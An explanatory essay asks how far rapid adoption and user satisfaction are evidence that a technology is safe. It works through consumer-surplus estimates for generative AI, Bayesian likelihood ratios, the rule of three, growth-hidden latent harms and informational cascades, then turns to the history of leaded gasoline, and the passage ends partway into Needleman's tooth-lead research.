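# What adoption speed and user satisfaction reveal about a technology's hidden harms

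## What do fast adoption and satisfied users show?

Some technologies, such as leaded gasoline, cigarettes and prescription opioids, spread quickly and pleased their users while doing serious harm. Much of the harm appeared late, fell on people other than the user, or was so thinly distributed across a population that hardly anyone noticed it. Other technologies spread just as fast and turned out to be fine. More than a billion people now use generative AI, software such as the chatbot ChatGPT that produces text, images or code on request, and many of them like it. It is unclear how much its popularity shows about whether it is safe.

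People often argue that if users choose a product, keep using it and say they like it, it must be good for them. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, defended a version of this argument before a jury in February 2026. The Los Angeles trial concerned whether social media platforms deliberately addict and harm children. According to Education Week's *Mark Zuckerberg Quizzed on Kids’ Instagram Use in Landmark Social Media Trial* (2026), he called it a "basic assumption" that "if something is valuable, people will use it more". The plaintiff's lawyer asked whether people also tend to use something more if it is addictive. Zuckerberg said he was not sure what to say to that and did not think it applied.

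Zuckerberg gave a better reply elsewhere in his testimony. In remarks quoted in Mashable's *Zuckerberg testifies in front of jury during social media addiction trial* (2026), he argued that a product that is bad for people might win more of their time for a while, but that people who are unhappy with it will eventually stop using it. This argument relies on lasting use rather than use alone.

Zuckerberg has applied the same reasoning to AI companions and AI therapists. He gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a guiding principle: "people are smart. They know what's valuable in their lives." He said that when a designer thinks a user's habit is bad and the user thinks it is valuable, the user is right most of the time. Patel broadly agreed but doubted that TikTok users would say they are happy with the time they spend there.

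### The economists' version

Zuckerberg sells the products he is defending, but the argument also has a much more respectable history in economics. There it rests on *revealed preference*, the inference that people value what they choose, which lets economists study preferences they can't observe directly. *Debiasing or regularisation?*, a paper on behavioural economics, describes a firm consensus that held until the 1980s. Economists assumed that each person ranks all the options consistently, and they treated the preferences revealed by her choices as a measure of her welfare, or even as its definition.

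In its strongest form, the argument is that users know their own work, tastes and budgets better than any regulator does. They might choose badly once, but they choose again every day, often with a rival product that is easy to switch to, so they have many chances to correct a mistake. Across millions of users, careless errors in opposite directions should roughly cancel out. An outsider who still thinks the product is bad for them then has to explain why so many people are wrong about their own lives.

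Economists can also estimate the benefit in dollars. *Consumer surplus* is the value users place on a product beyond what they pay for it. Someone who would pay $30 for a service that costs $20 gains $10. Nearly all the value of a free product is consumer surplus, which sales figures don't include. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, in a Wall Street Journal article excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), call consumer surplus "a more direct measure of economic well-being than GDP". They estimate that generative AI produced about $97 billion of consumer surplus in the US in 2024, while the main vendors' US revenue was roughly $7 billion.

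People's choices are a less reliable guide to their welfare under some known conditions. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes revealed preferences, which account for what a person does, from normative preferences, which represent her actual interests. Its abstract lists five conditions that make the two more likely to differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose consequences unfold over time. A chatbot that comes built into a phone, works in ways few users understand and has existed for only a few years meets most of these conditions.

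### Uptake, continued use and stated satisfaction

"Popularity" covers three different measurements, and each has its own blind spot.

Uptake, the number of people who start using a product, mostly reflects what they expected of it and how hard it was to avoid. When Patel credited Meta's AI app with a billion users, Zuckerberg corrected him, saying that the standalone app was only just launching and that people mostly used the assistant inside WhatsApp. Many of those users had never looked for an AI product. Beshears and colleagues, quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Revealed preferences* (2008), advise giving more weight to the choices people make after long experience, because early choices tend to be further from their real interests.

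Measuring continued use follows that advice, so the argument from retention is stronger than the one from uptake. But a count of current users leaves out everyone who quit, including anyone who quit because the product hurt them. It also doesn't distinguish people who stay because the product helps from those who stay out of habit or because leaving is too difficult or expensive. In a *product market trap*, many people use a product they would prefer did not exist.

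Satisfaction surveys can reveal some harms that usage figures miss, since a person can use an app for two hours a day and still report that she regrets it. Beshears and colleagues think such self-reports deserve some weight for that reason. But people can only report what they have noticed, and satisfaction surveys usually go only to users.

### What a user is able to judge

Whether any of these measurements bears on safety depends on which of a product's qualities its users can perceive. Economists use the term search quality for something a buyer can judge before buying, such as the colour of a coat. An experience quality, such as the taste of a restaurant meal, is one that a buyer can judge only by using the product. A buyer cannot judge a *credence quality* even after using the product.

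*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) explains credence goods through car repair. A car breaks down and needs only a small adjustment, but the mechanic replaces the engine. The customer can see that the problem has gone, but he can't tell whether he needed a new engine, and he may not even know whether he got one. He could easily leave satisfied and recommend the garage to his friends.

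Such mistakes appear to be common. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a US Department of Transportation survey estimating that more than half of auto repairs were unnecessary. They also cite a Swiss study of seven major operations, in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of them than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Doctors' families may be healthier, so needless surgery may not explain the whole gap. But one would also expect a gap if patients who could judge the advice turned some of it down. Ordinary patients' satisfaction would not reveal needless surgery, because they cannot know how they would have fared without the operation.

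Safety is often a credence quality, and four terms help to say why.

- *Latent harm* is harm already being caused that users and observers cannot yet see. A pipe leaking inside a wall rots the timber for months before a stain comes through the paint.
- *Latency* is the time between exposure to a cause and the appearance of its harm. With sunburn it is a few hours, which is long enough to spend a very pleasant afternoon getting burnt.
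- *Diffuse harm* is harm spread over so many people that no single case stands out. A fuel pump that delivers one percent less than its display shows takes a few cents from each driver and a large sum from the town.
- An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person who chooses to use the product. A leaf blower at seven in the morning suits its owner and wakes the street.

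Latent harms, diffuse harms and externalities create different problems for the argument from popularity. Users exposed to a latent harm will honestly report satisfaction until the harm appears, so a long record of satisfied use is stronger evidence against a fast-acting hazard than a slow one. Waiting may not reveal a diffuse harm, because no individual loses enough to complain or to trace the cause. With an externality, a user can be entirely right that a product serves her own interests while it harms her neighbours. Externalities can also be benefits, in which case popularity understates how much good a product does.

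### Generative AI as a worked case

People have adopted generative AI very quickly. Fruits and Stout (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, report that Americans took it up faster than personal computers or the internet at comparable stages. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, passed one billion active users by the end of July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Two months later, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Facebook took eight and a half years from its launch to reach a billion users, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*.

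Most ChatGPT users pay nothing. In early December 2026 it had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying users, or roughly one in twelve, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg. Economists can't infer from the price how much the non-paying users value the product, so they have to ask them.

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) measured *willingness to accept*, the smallest payment for which a person would give up something they have. They surveyed American users of generative AI through Prolific, an online survey platform, and kept 1,491 responses from July 2025 and 1,908 from March 2026. They asked each respondent a hypothetical yes-or-no question about whether they would give up all AI tools for a month, starting the next day, in exchange for a single sum drawn at random from seven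 amounts between $1 and $500.

One yes or no does not pin down a person's price. But because chance decides who sees which offer, the answers together show what share of users would accept at each amount. The researchers fitted a curve to those shares:

Pr(accept an offer of p dollars) = Λ(α + β ln p)

Here Λ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and the data determine α and β. The median is the offer that half the users would accept. Λ equals one half when the expression in brackets is zero, so the median is exp(−α/β). The mean is the area under the curve that shows the share of users who would refuse each offer, from $0 to the $500 cap.

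| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean willingness to accept, per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median willingness to accept, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| US users aged 18–64 | 98.78 million | 115.33 million |
| Consumer surplus, per year | $116.2 billion | $172.3 billion |

The user numbers come from census counts and a separate adoption survey. In that survey, the share of US adults using generative AI rose from 45% in August 2024 to 56% in November 2025. Multiplying $124.50 per user per month by 115.33 million users and 12 months gives an annual surplus of $172.3 billion.

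The gap between mean and median deserves more attention than the headline total. In 2025, half of all users would have given up every AI tool for a month for less than the price of a sandwich. Slides by Collis from the same line of research, which date the $98 mean to 2024, help explain how the average could be so high. When offered $1, 55.9% of users would keep their AI tools. That share falls to 27.5% at $150 and 12.2% at $400. Joining the points on his curve with straight lines gives an average of about $98, and the 27.5% who would refuse $150 account for roughly $91 of it. Nearly all of the surplus therefore goes to a committed minority. The typical user in 2025 was close to indifferent, which a count of weekly users would not show.

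Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* reports that a July 2026 survey put the annual surplus at $183 billion, up 58% in a year. The value per user had slipped slightly since March, and the growth came from new users.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues are open about the limits of their method. People may answer a hypothetical offer differently from a real one. The cap pulls the estimate down, since 12% of respondents refused even $500. The authors also state that theirs is not a full welfare analysis, because it leaves out externalities and other side effects, among which they name "digital addiction" and the loss or gain of expertise. (Brynjolfsson also co-founded Workhelix, a company that helps businesses adopt AI, as The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* points out.)

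Omitting addiction is a particular problem because addiction would raise the measured surplus. Frequency of use was the strongest predictor of a high valuation, and the median for regular users was about $37 a month higher than for infrequent users. Someone who refuses $500 to give up a tool because it has made her far better at her job gives the same answer as someone who refuses because she can no longer work without it.

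The textbook chapter *Asymmetric Information* gives a simpler example of the same problem. When shoppers buy a weak insect repellent believing that it works, their demand curve implies a substantial consumer surplus. If the repellent does nothing, the true surplus is negative because they paid for something with no benefit. The AI survey likewise measures what users believe a month of access is worth to them. Their estimate is probably sound for benefits they can judge themselves, such as an hour saved on a dull report. For credence qualities, the estimate includes any mistakes users make, and surveying more users of the same kind would not remove those mistakes. Popularity might still be some evidence of safety, but its strength depends on how often harmful products also become popular.

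## How much evidence of safety is popularity?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, puts a number on that strength. It is simplest to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 10% chance of serious harm corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Multiplying the old odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds:

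odds of harm, given popularity = prior odds of harm × Pr(popular if harmful) / Pr(popular if safe)

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, likelihood ratios, which compare how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, "carry the full import of the evidence". A billion users are therefore no evidence of safety if a harmful product would have been just as likely as a safe one to attract them.

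Suppose a new product has a 10% chance of causing serious harm, and 60% of safe products of its kind become popular. The strength of popularity as evidence of safety then depends on how often the harmful ones become popular. All the inputs in this table are illustrative.

| Kind of harm | Popular if harmful | Popular if safe | Likelihood ratio | Chance of serious harm, given popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
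| Immediate and obvious | 5% | 60% | 1/12 | 0.9% |
| Latent | 60% | 60% | 1 | 10% |
| From a habit-forming product | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% |

A hair dye that burns the scalp belongs in the top row. Few such products stay popular once customers have tried them, so popularity lowers the odds of harm from 1:9 to 1:108 and is excellent evidence of safety. If the harm is latent, customers have no reason to stay away, and popularity leaves the chance of harm at 10%. The bottom row covers products that hurt people and also keep them coming back, for which popularity is mild evidence of danger. The lawyer who asked Zuckerberg whether people use addictive things more was in effect putting social media in the bottom row. Zuckerberg replied that unhappy users eventually leave, which would put it in the top row.

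Usually nobody knows in advance which row a product belongs in. Suppose the 10% consists of a 5% chance of obvious harm and a 5% chance of latent harm. Once the product becomes popular, the total falls to about 5.7%, and latent harm makes up 92% of what is left. Popularity is good news here, but almost all the remaining risk is of the kind that popularity cannot reveal, so counting more users is a poor way to look for it.

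Combining several measures of popularity adds little evidence of safety. If users can't perceive a harm and it doesn't affect their behaviour, high uptake, continued use and stated satisfaction are all as likely for a harmful technology as for a safe one. Each measure then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and so their combined ratio is also 1.

The calculation is weakest in its prior, which should reflect how often comparable technologies prove harmful, and in its reliance on people to think of each harm before they can estimate its effect on sales. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that doctors may not have identified every disorder a patient could have, and that adding an overlooked possibility can only lower the probability of those already listed. A probability of safety that considers only the harms people have thought of is therefore an upper bound.

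### When nobody has reported a harm

Another point in a popular product's favour is often that many people have used it and nobody has reported a particular injury. Statisticians use the rule of three to judge how strong this evidence is. If none of n people suffers some event, one can be 95% confident that the risk is at most about 3/n.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch 1995) explains the derivation to surgeons. If each patient has a risk x of an adverse event, the chance that none of n patients has one is (1 − x)^n. The largest risk that still leaves a 5% chance of no events solves (1 − x)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for a reasonably large n the solution is close to 3/n.

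Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Yet the upper limits on the risk of such an injury ranged from 0.4% to 12%, with higher limits for smaller series, so a small series with no such injuries was weak evidence of safety.

These are upper limits, and the true risk may be far lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends combining a zero count with whatever else is known about the risk, and warns that using the 95% limit out of caution can backfire in later decisions.

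If nobody among ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users had reported a certain harm, the rule would put its rate at 1 in 400 million at most, or three people among all those users. But this assumes that any harm would have appeared by now and that someone would have recognised and reported it. For any drug trial with "zero events", *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

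The formula can include those conditions. Let a be the share of eventual harms that have already appeared, b the share of those that someone recognises as caused by the product, and c the share of recognised harms that someone reports. The bound becomes 3/(n × a × b × c), and there is no bound if any of the three shares is zero. For a million users, the simple rule gives an upper bound of three victims. If a, b and c are each one in ten, the million users provide only as much evidence as a thousand would under the simple rule, and the bound rises to 0.3%, or 3,000 victims.

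Drug-safety assessors already allow for underreporting. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* describes multiplying the observed cases by up to ten when checking whether there are more than chance would produce. Multiplying has no effect when no cases have been reported, so the correction has to be applied to the number of people observed instead.

Recognition may be the hardest of the three to estimate. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, note that drug studies often define safety outcomes less precisely at the outset than they define benefits. If doctors apply the criteria for liver damage inconsistently, for example, a real link between a drug and liver damage will usually look weaker than it is. Consumer products generally have no agreed criteria for harm and no doctor checking for it.

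### Rapid growth hides slow harms

When a product spreads quickly, most of its users are new, and harms that develop slowly have not had time to affect them. The faster the product is growing, the smaller the share of its harms that have already appeared.

Suppose the number of users doubles every D years, and the product harms a share p of them, each exactly L years after they start. Assume also that nobody quits. The people whose harm is visible today all started at least L years ago. The user base has doubled L/D times since then, so those early users are a fraction 2^(−L/D) of today's total. The share of current users with visible harm is therefore

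visible share = p × 2^(−L/D)

If the number of users doubles every year and the harm takes five years to appear, only one in 32 current users has used the product long enough to show it. A product that will eventually harm 10% of its users will therefore appear to have harmed about 0.3%.

The apparent rate also stays constant for as long as the growth rate does, because the number of visible victims and the number of users both double each year. An observer who checks every year will find the same 0.3% and may reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the estimate has settled.

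Real delays vary from person to person, so the factor 2^(−L/D) becomes its average over all possible delays. With growth rate r = ln 2/D, this average is the expected value of e^(−rL). If the delays follow an exponential distribution with mean T, in which many are short and a few are very long, the average is 1/(1 + rT). With yearly doubling and a mean delay of five years, about 22% of the harm is visible, compared with 3% when everyone's delay is exactly five years.

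Variation in the delay helps because some victims fall ill early, so the first few unusual cases are valuable. It helps much less if there is a minimum delay. If nobody can show harm for four years and the remaining delay averages one year, the mean delay is still five years, but the visible fraction of harm drops back to about 4%.

Epidemiologists face the same problem when a new disease is spreading. Deaths lag behind infections, so dividing deaths so far by cases so far makes the disease look milder than it is. *Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Nishiura, Klinkenberg and colleagues, 2009) corrects this ratio by dividing it by the same factor, which is 1/(1 + rT) when delays are exponential. Using only data up to 27 March from the 2003 Hong Kong outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, the method gave an estimated fatality rate of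 18.1% (95% confidence interval 10.5% to 28.1%). The final figure was 17.2%.

Nishiura and colleagues also combined the correction with the rule of three, using the first weeks of swine flu in 2009. By 24 April, Canada had 91 confirmed cases in their data and no deaths. The rule of three alone would put the fatality rate below about 3.3%, but after allowing for patients who might still die, the researchers could only put it below 16.8%. The United States had 42 cases and no deaths by 21 April, and its corrected limit was 21.2%. Canada's limit was only slightly lower, despite more than twice as many cases, because its outbreak was growing faster and more of its patients had only just fallen ill. The researchers warn against taking zero deaths as a sign of a "benign" virus before there are a substantial number of cases.

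When growth slows, a larger share of the eventual harm becomes visible. Suppose the product with yearly doubling and a five-year delay stops gaining users. The visible share rises from 3% to 6% after one year, then to 12.5%, 25%, 50% and finally 100%. This would look like a sudden epidemic, and people would probably look for a recent change in the product, even if the only change was in the number of new users. Similarly, the crude death rate for SARS in Hong Kong rose from 5.3% on 17 April 2003 to 17.0% at the end of the outbreak, according to *Estimating the case fatality ratio for COVID-19 using a time-shifted distribution analysis*.

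The calculation does not require a constant growth rate, which few products have. *A novel method to monitor COVID-19 fatality rate in real-time* gives the general version of Nishiura's correction, which weights each day's new cases by the probability that a fatal case would have ended in death by now. For a harm with a fixed delay of L years, the equivalent is to divide the number of users L years ago by the number today.

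ChatGPT's user numbers allow a rough version of this. *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (문, 2026) reports that it passed 100 million weekly users in late 2023, about a year after launch, and 200 million in August 2024. Even if everyone who used it weekly in late 2023 still does, they make up one in twelve of today's 1.2 billion users. So at least eleven-twelfths of any harm that takes three years of weekly use to appear would still be invisible. If ChatGPT stopped growing now, the visible rate of such a harm would rise about twelvefold by the end of 2029.

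ChatGPT's growth slowed for a while. 문 reports that ChatGPT took five months to go from 900 million users to a billion. Growth then sped up again, and after the jump to 1.2 billion, about a sixth of users were new. The formula also doesn't account for OpenAI replacing the models behind ChatGPT several times, so even people with three years' experience have spent most of it using something other than the current product.

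### Why a million adopters are not a million judgments

So far, popularity has counted as a single fact in the likelihood ratio. A defender of the argument from popularity might object that popularity is millions of facts, because each user made a separate decision. If each decision contained even a little information about safety, the total evidence would be overwhelming.

Popularity would be good evidence of safety if people decided independently. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, show that it can be very poor evidence when people watch each other. In their basic model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has some private information, which is correct with probability q, somewhat more than one half. Each can also see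 what earlier people chose, but not their private information.

Ana goes first and follows her own information. Bilal sees that Ana adopted, so he knows that her information was favourable. If his is favourable too, he adopts. If it is unfavourable, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose they both adopt. Chloe should then adopt even if her own information is unfavourable, because Ana's was certainly favourable and Bilal's probably was. Everyone after Chloe can work out that she would have adopted either way, so they learn nothing from her choice about what she knew. They are in the same position as her, so they adopt as well.

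This is an informational cascade. Everyone in it behaves sensibly, but the choices from Chloe onwards add no new information, so a million adoptions may reflect only what two people knew, or what one person knew and a coin toss.

Cascades start quickly. Even when private information is barely better than guessing, the chance that ten people get through without starting one is less than 0.1%. The probability that the eventual cascade is the right one is

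q(q + 1) / (2(1 − q + q²))

If each person's information is right 60% of the time, the crowd ends up right 63% of the time. By comparison, a majority vote among 101 people who each relied on their own information would be right about 98% of the time.

Under Bayes' rule, a few independent adopters can be much stronger evidence of safety than a large cascade. Suppose the chance of serious harm is again 10%, and each person's information about it has a probability q of 60% of being right. One independent adopter lowers the chance of harm to 6.9%. A cascade of a million adopters lowers it to 6.1%, while ten independent adopters lower it to 0.2%. If the harm is latent and nobody has any information about it, q is 50%, and even a million independent adopters leave the chance at 10%.

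The model is deliberately simple, and real markets have more ways of correcting mistakes. People try products and tell their friends about them. They also choose how much to use a product. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a review by the same economists with Omer Tamuz, explains that cascades need not form when people can adjust their behaviour by degrees, because small differences in what they know still show up in what they do. Hours of use or money spent may therefore be more informative than the number of accounts.

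Still, good evidence shows that popularity partly reflects earlier popularity. The review describes an experiment in which people could see which songs others had downloaded. The researchers ran several separate music markets, and a song's popularity in one correlated only very weakly with its popularity in another. Earlier ratings can also influence later ones. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) reports a field experiment in which a small artificial boost to randomly chosen social media posts raised their final ratings by 11% on average. The same boost had no such effect on comments, so the strength of herding varies.

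Cascades also break easily because they rest on so little information. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a public signal weaker than one person's private information can be enough to break one, "even if millions subsequently imitated". They therefore argue that smoking's popularity is no reason not to investigate its effects.

Farmers in a New Mexico village took up a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as their old seed. The share of growers planting it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949 because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse. The early adoption rate was little evidence of how the corn tasted, which the villagers judged by eating it for a couple of years.

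### The harms that satisfied use helps rule out

Users can judge taste, and the argument from popularity works well for harms they can judge in the same way. If people are free to stop using a product, wide and satisfied use is good evidence against harms that affect the users themselves soon after they start and that they can notice and connect to the product. A product with a common harm of this kind would lose its customers, so it belongs in the top row of the table.

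Large numbers of users are especially useful for ruling out rare harms of this sort. A trial of 3,000 people in which nobody is harmed can only show that the risk is below about 1 in 1,000. A kettle that gave one user in 100,000 a severe electric shock would probably pass such a trial, but among ten million owners it would injure about a hundred people, and most of them would know the kettle was to blame. In this respect, a popular product can be better tested than an obscure one. However, the injury has to stand out from the *background rate*, meaning how often it would occur without the product. Electric shocks from kettles stand out, but poor sleep among kettle owners would not, because many people sleep poorly anyway.

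User satisfaction can be good evidence about one property of a product and weak evidence about another. If millions of programmers are happy with the code an AI system writes for them, the code probably runs, since they would find out within minutes if it didn't. Their satisfaction is much weaker evidence that the code has no security holes, which they might discover only after someone breaks in.

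## Why did leaded gasoline spread despite early warnings?

Drivers in the 1920s could hear the benefit of leaded gasoline as soon as they climbed a hill. On ordinary fuel, a hard-working engine often knocked, a rattle caused by fuel burning too abruptly, and lead stopped it. The exhaust spread lead over the streets, where other people breathed it in, and children suffered most. These people had not chosen the product, and drivers could not have learned of the harm from anything they noticed at the wheel.

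### Ordinary use as the safety test

Charles Kettering, the head of research at General Motors, explained the appeal of lead at a May 1925 conference, transcribed in the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925). An engine gets more work from each gallon if it compresses the mixture of fuel and air more before igniting it, but this also makes ordinary gasoline knock. To stop the knocking, his laboratory tried adding iodine, aniline and compounds of selenium and tellurium, and then lead, "almost as a last resort". Tetraethyl lead, a liquid that dissolves in gasoline, worked at about 0.08% of the fuel, while iodine had to make up about 3%.

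According to *Ethyl*, a history of the additive (Kovarik, 2005), the laboratory made the discovery on 9 December 1921, and a penny's worth was enough to treat a gallon of gasoline. Sales began in February 1923. In 1924, General Motors, its part-owner DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Corporation, a name that didn't mention lead.

Doctors already knew that lead was a slow, cumulative poison. In October 1922, four months before leaded gasoline first went on sale, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?* uses government archives to trace what happened to his warning. One official suggested experiments, but the director of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and would have little practical value, because ordinary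 use "should show whether there is a risk to man".

The Surgeon General then asked the manufacturers whether they had considered public health. Thomas Midgley, the General Motors chemist who had led the search for an additive, replied that they had thought about it very seriously, though "no actual experimental data has been taken". He was still confident that the average street would have no detectable lead. Leaded gasoline went into ordinary use before its safety had been tested, and nobody had arranged to measure its effects.

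The first victims were the workers who made the concentrated additive. Some became violent, and many saw insects that weren't there. At Standard Oil's Bayway plant in New Jersey, Rosner and Markowitz count five dead and 35 severely ill among 49 workers in October 1924, and at least six earlier deaths at two other plants. Kovarik (1994), in *The Ethyl conflict & the media*, gives a higher total of at least 17 deaths, and the figures in Kovarik's later history add up to at least 19. No government agency had compiled an official list.

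These poisonings were sudden and horrifying, so they made the front pages, and New York City and several other places banned leaded gasoline. But they drew attention to a factory hazard that the companies could largely fix with better ventilation and closed machinery, measures that would do nothing about the lead in the exhaust.

### "No ill effects thus far have been reported"

On 30 October 1924, Midgley poured what he said was tetraethyl lead over his hands in front of reporters and told them he would happily do it every day. According to Rosner and Markowitz, he had spent part of the previous year in Florida recovering from lead poisoning. Standard Oil appealed to the product's popularity in a formal statement the same day, which Kovarik reproduces. It said the diluted product had been on sale for over a year at more than 10,000 outlets, and that nobody had so far reported any harm from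 it.

Several speakers developed this argument at the Surgeon General's conference on 20 May 1925. Henry Vaughan, a Detroit health official, had the best data. His department had interviewed 170 filling-station workers who had handled the additive or the gasoline for an average of 11 months. Of these, 137 had spilled it on themselves or been splashed, and most had simply wiped it off. Nine had been ill at some point, and the only one who blamed the gasoline withdrew the claim under further questioning.

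That is decent evidence against fast, obvious poisoning, but very weak evidence about a poison that builds up in the bones for years. By the rule of three, the risk of fast, obvious poisoning over those 11 months was probably below about 1.8%.

Emery Hayhurst, speaking for Ohio's health department, had written to 13 cities. Eleven replied, and none had heard of any illness from the fuel. He accepted that people might not yet have had enough exposure to show slow accumulation, but he thought that more than two years of sales should have produced at least some suspected cases. (He was also a paid consultant to Ethyl, as Rosner and Markowitz discovered.)

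Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist and fierce critic of leaded gasoline, answered that hardly one good doctor in a thousand would recognise mild poisoning from inhaled lead. In Danbury, Connecticut, he had seen doctors miss mercury poisoning even in hat-makers whose hands shook too badly to lift a glass of water. If Henderson was right, Hayhurst's cities would have reported no cases even if there had been some.

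The Navy gave the clearest version of the argument that users' acceptance of leaded gasoline was a sign of its safety. Commander E. E. Wilson told the conference that the Navy had to withdraw two other special fuels because his men disliked them so much, largely for their smell. The men had no such objection to leaded gasoline. They spilled it on themselves freely, and their officers had trouble getting them to wash it off. Wilson found this reassuring because men using a fuel "would object immediately if they thought it dangerous".

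Henderson had already explained why the sailors' preferences shouldn't reassure anyone. He said that chlorine and hydrogen sulphide are very poisonous but seldom kill workers, because chlorine is so irritating and hydrogen sulphide smells so bad that people get away from them. Tetraethyl lead gave no such warning, so the sailors' preferences were good evidence only about smell.

Frank Howard, speaking for the companies, summed up customers' experience as "a 100 per cent record". But that spring Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded gasoline would be "in nearly universal use" before the public and the government noticed the danger. By his reasoning, if leaded gasoline was harmful, its sales would still grow for a long time without complaints.

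### The 1926 verdict

Ethyl suspended sales in May 1925 while a committee of medical experts investigated. The committee, which had about seven months, compared 134 drivers and garage workers who used leaded gasoline with 57 who did not. It also examined 61 men from factories with heavy exposure to lead dust. The tests found some damage to red blood cells but no obvious lead poisoning among the gasoline users, according to Kovarik.

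In January 1926 the committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds" for a ban, provided that regulations controlled how companies distributed and used the fuel. In effect, it had found no immediate threat to the public. But its members warned that longer experience might reveal chronic disease even from the small amounts of lead they had seen stored in the body, and that wider use might create conditions they had not studied. They urged Congress to pay for further research.

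That research never happened. Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical consultant, wrote that since there was no evidence of immediate danger, the industry should pay for any further studies. It did, and he ran them. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) traces this arrangement to the 1925 conference, where Kehoe promised that the company would stop selling leaded gasoline at once if anyone could show "an actual hazard". In practice, this meant that sales continued while evidence of a hazard was missing, and that the seller paid for most of the search for it.

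Sales resumed in June 1926. From 1930 to 1976, about 90% of US gasoline contained lead, according to Kovarik. Nriagu reports that American engines burned more than six million tons of lead between 1926 and 1985.

### Losing the comparison group

Lead accumulates, so the damage came long after any particular tank of fuel. The damage to each child was also too small for parents to notice. A recent estimate puts the average loss at 2.6 IQ points, far less than the ordinary difference between siblings. Even a driver who knew all this had little reason to change fuel for her own family's sake, because nearly all the lead her children breathed came from other people's cars.

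Researchers can often find harms that individuals can't, by comparing people who were exposed with people who were not. As leaded gasoline spread, fewer and fewer people remained unexposed. Kehoe had already run into a similar problem in his laboratory, where he found almost the same amount of lead in guinea pigs treated with leaded gasoline as in untreated ones. Dust from returned cans of the additive had contaminated the room. Kehoe admitted to the conference that this had completely spoiled his measurement of how much lead the animals absorbed from the gasoline. Once lead dust had settled on every American city, studies of people had the same flaw, but it was much harder to detect.

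In 1925 scientists could still find people with no measurable lead in their bones. Joseph Aub of Harvard told the conference that he had analysed bones from 26 amputation patients. Seven contained lead, and most of those seven patients had previously been exposed to it. His methods were crude by later standards and would have missed small amounts, but they distinguished an exposed minority from the other patients. Forty years later, researchers no longer had an unexposed majority to use for comparison.

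### Typical, natural and safe

Kehoe kept finding lead in people who had never worked with it. He concluded that the human body had always contained lead, that it excreted about as much as it took in, and that lead was harmless below a threshold. For children, he put the threshold at about 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood.

This reasoning is wrong in two ways. A typical level of lead is not necessarily a natural one, because if everyone is exposed, measuring more people only gives a more precise estimate of the contamination. The apparent good health of people with that level also doesn't show that the level is safe, because they seem well only compared with neighbours who have just as much lead in their bodies.

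Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, uncovered the first mistake while trying to date the Earth. He had to measure tiny amounts of lead in meteorites, but lead from the air, his clothes and his hair kept contaminating the samples. After building a laboratory clean enough to keep it out, he realised that earlier researchers had mistaken this contamination for the natural background level.

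In 1965 Patterson estimated from geochemical evidence that Americans typically carried at least 100 times the natural amount of lead. He also estimated that city air, at about 1 microgram of lead per cubic metre, held about 2,000 times as much as air before industry. Later work on Arctic ice confirmed that lead had risen sharply since the industrial revolution. Kehoe, who reviewed Patterson's paper, recommended publishing it so that others could see how wrong it was, according to Kovarik.

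Patterson's measurements showed that typical lead levels were not natural, but this did not prove them harmful. He argued that outright lead poisoning was the extreme end of a continuous range of effects, but researchers still had to look for the milder ones.

### Evidence from children's teeth

The paediatrician Herbert Needleman found a way to look for them without an unexposed group. He compared children who had absorbed more lead with children who had absorbed less, measuring the lead in their baby teeth, which store it for years. According to The Pump Handle, a public health blog, his team recruited first and second graders in two Massachusetts towns, and teachers collected the teeth and rated each child's behaviour.

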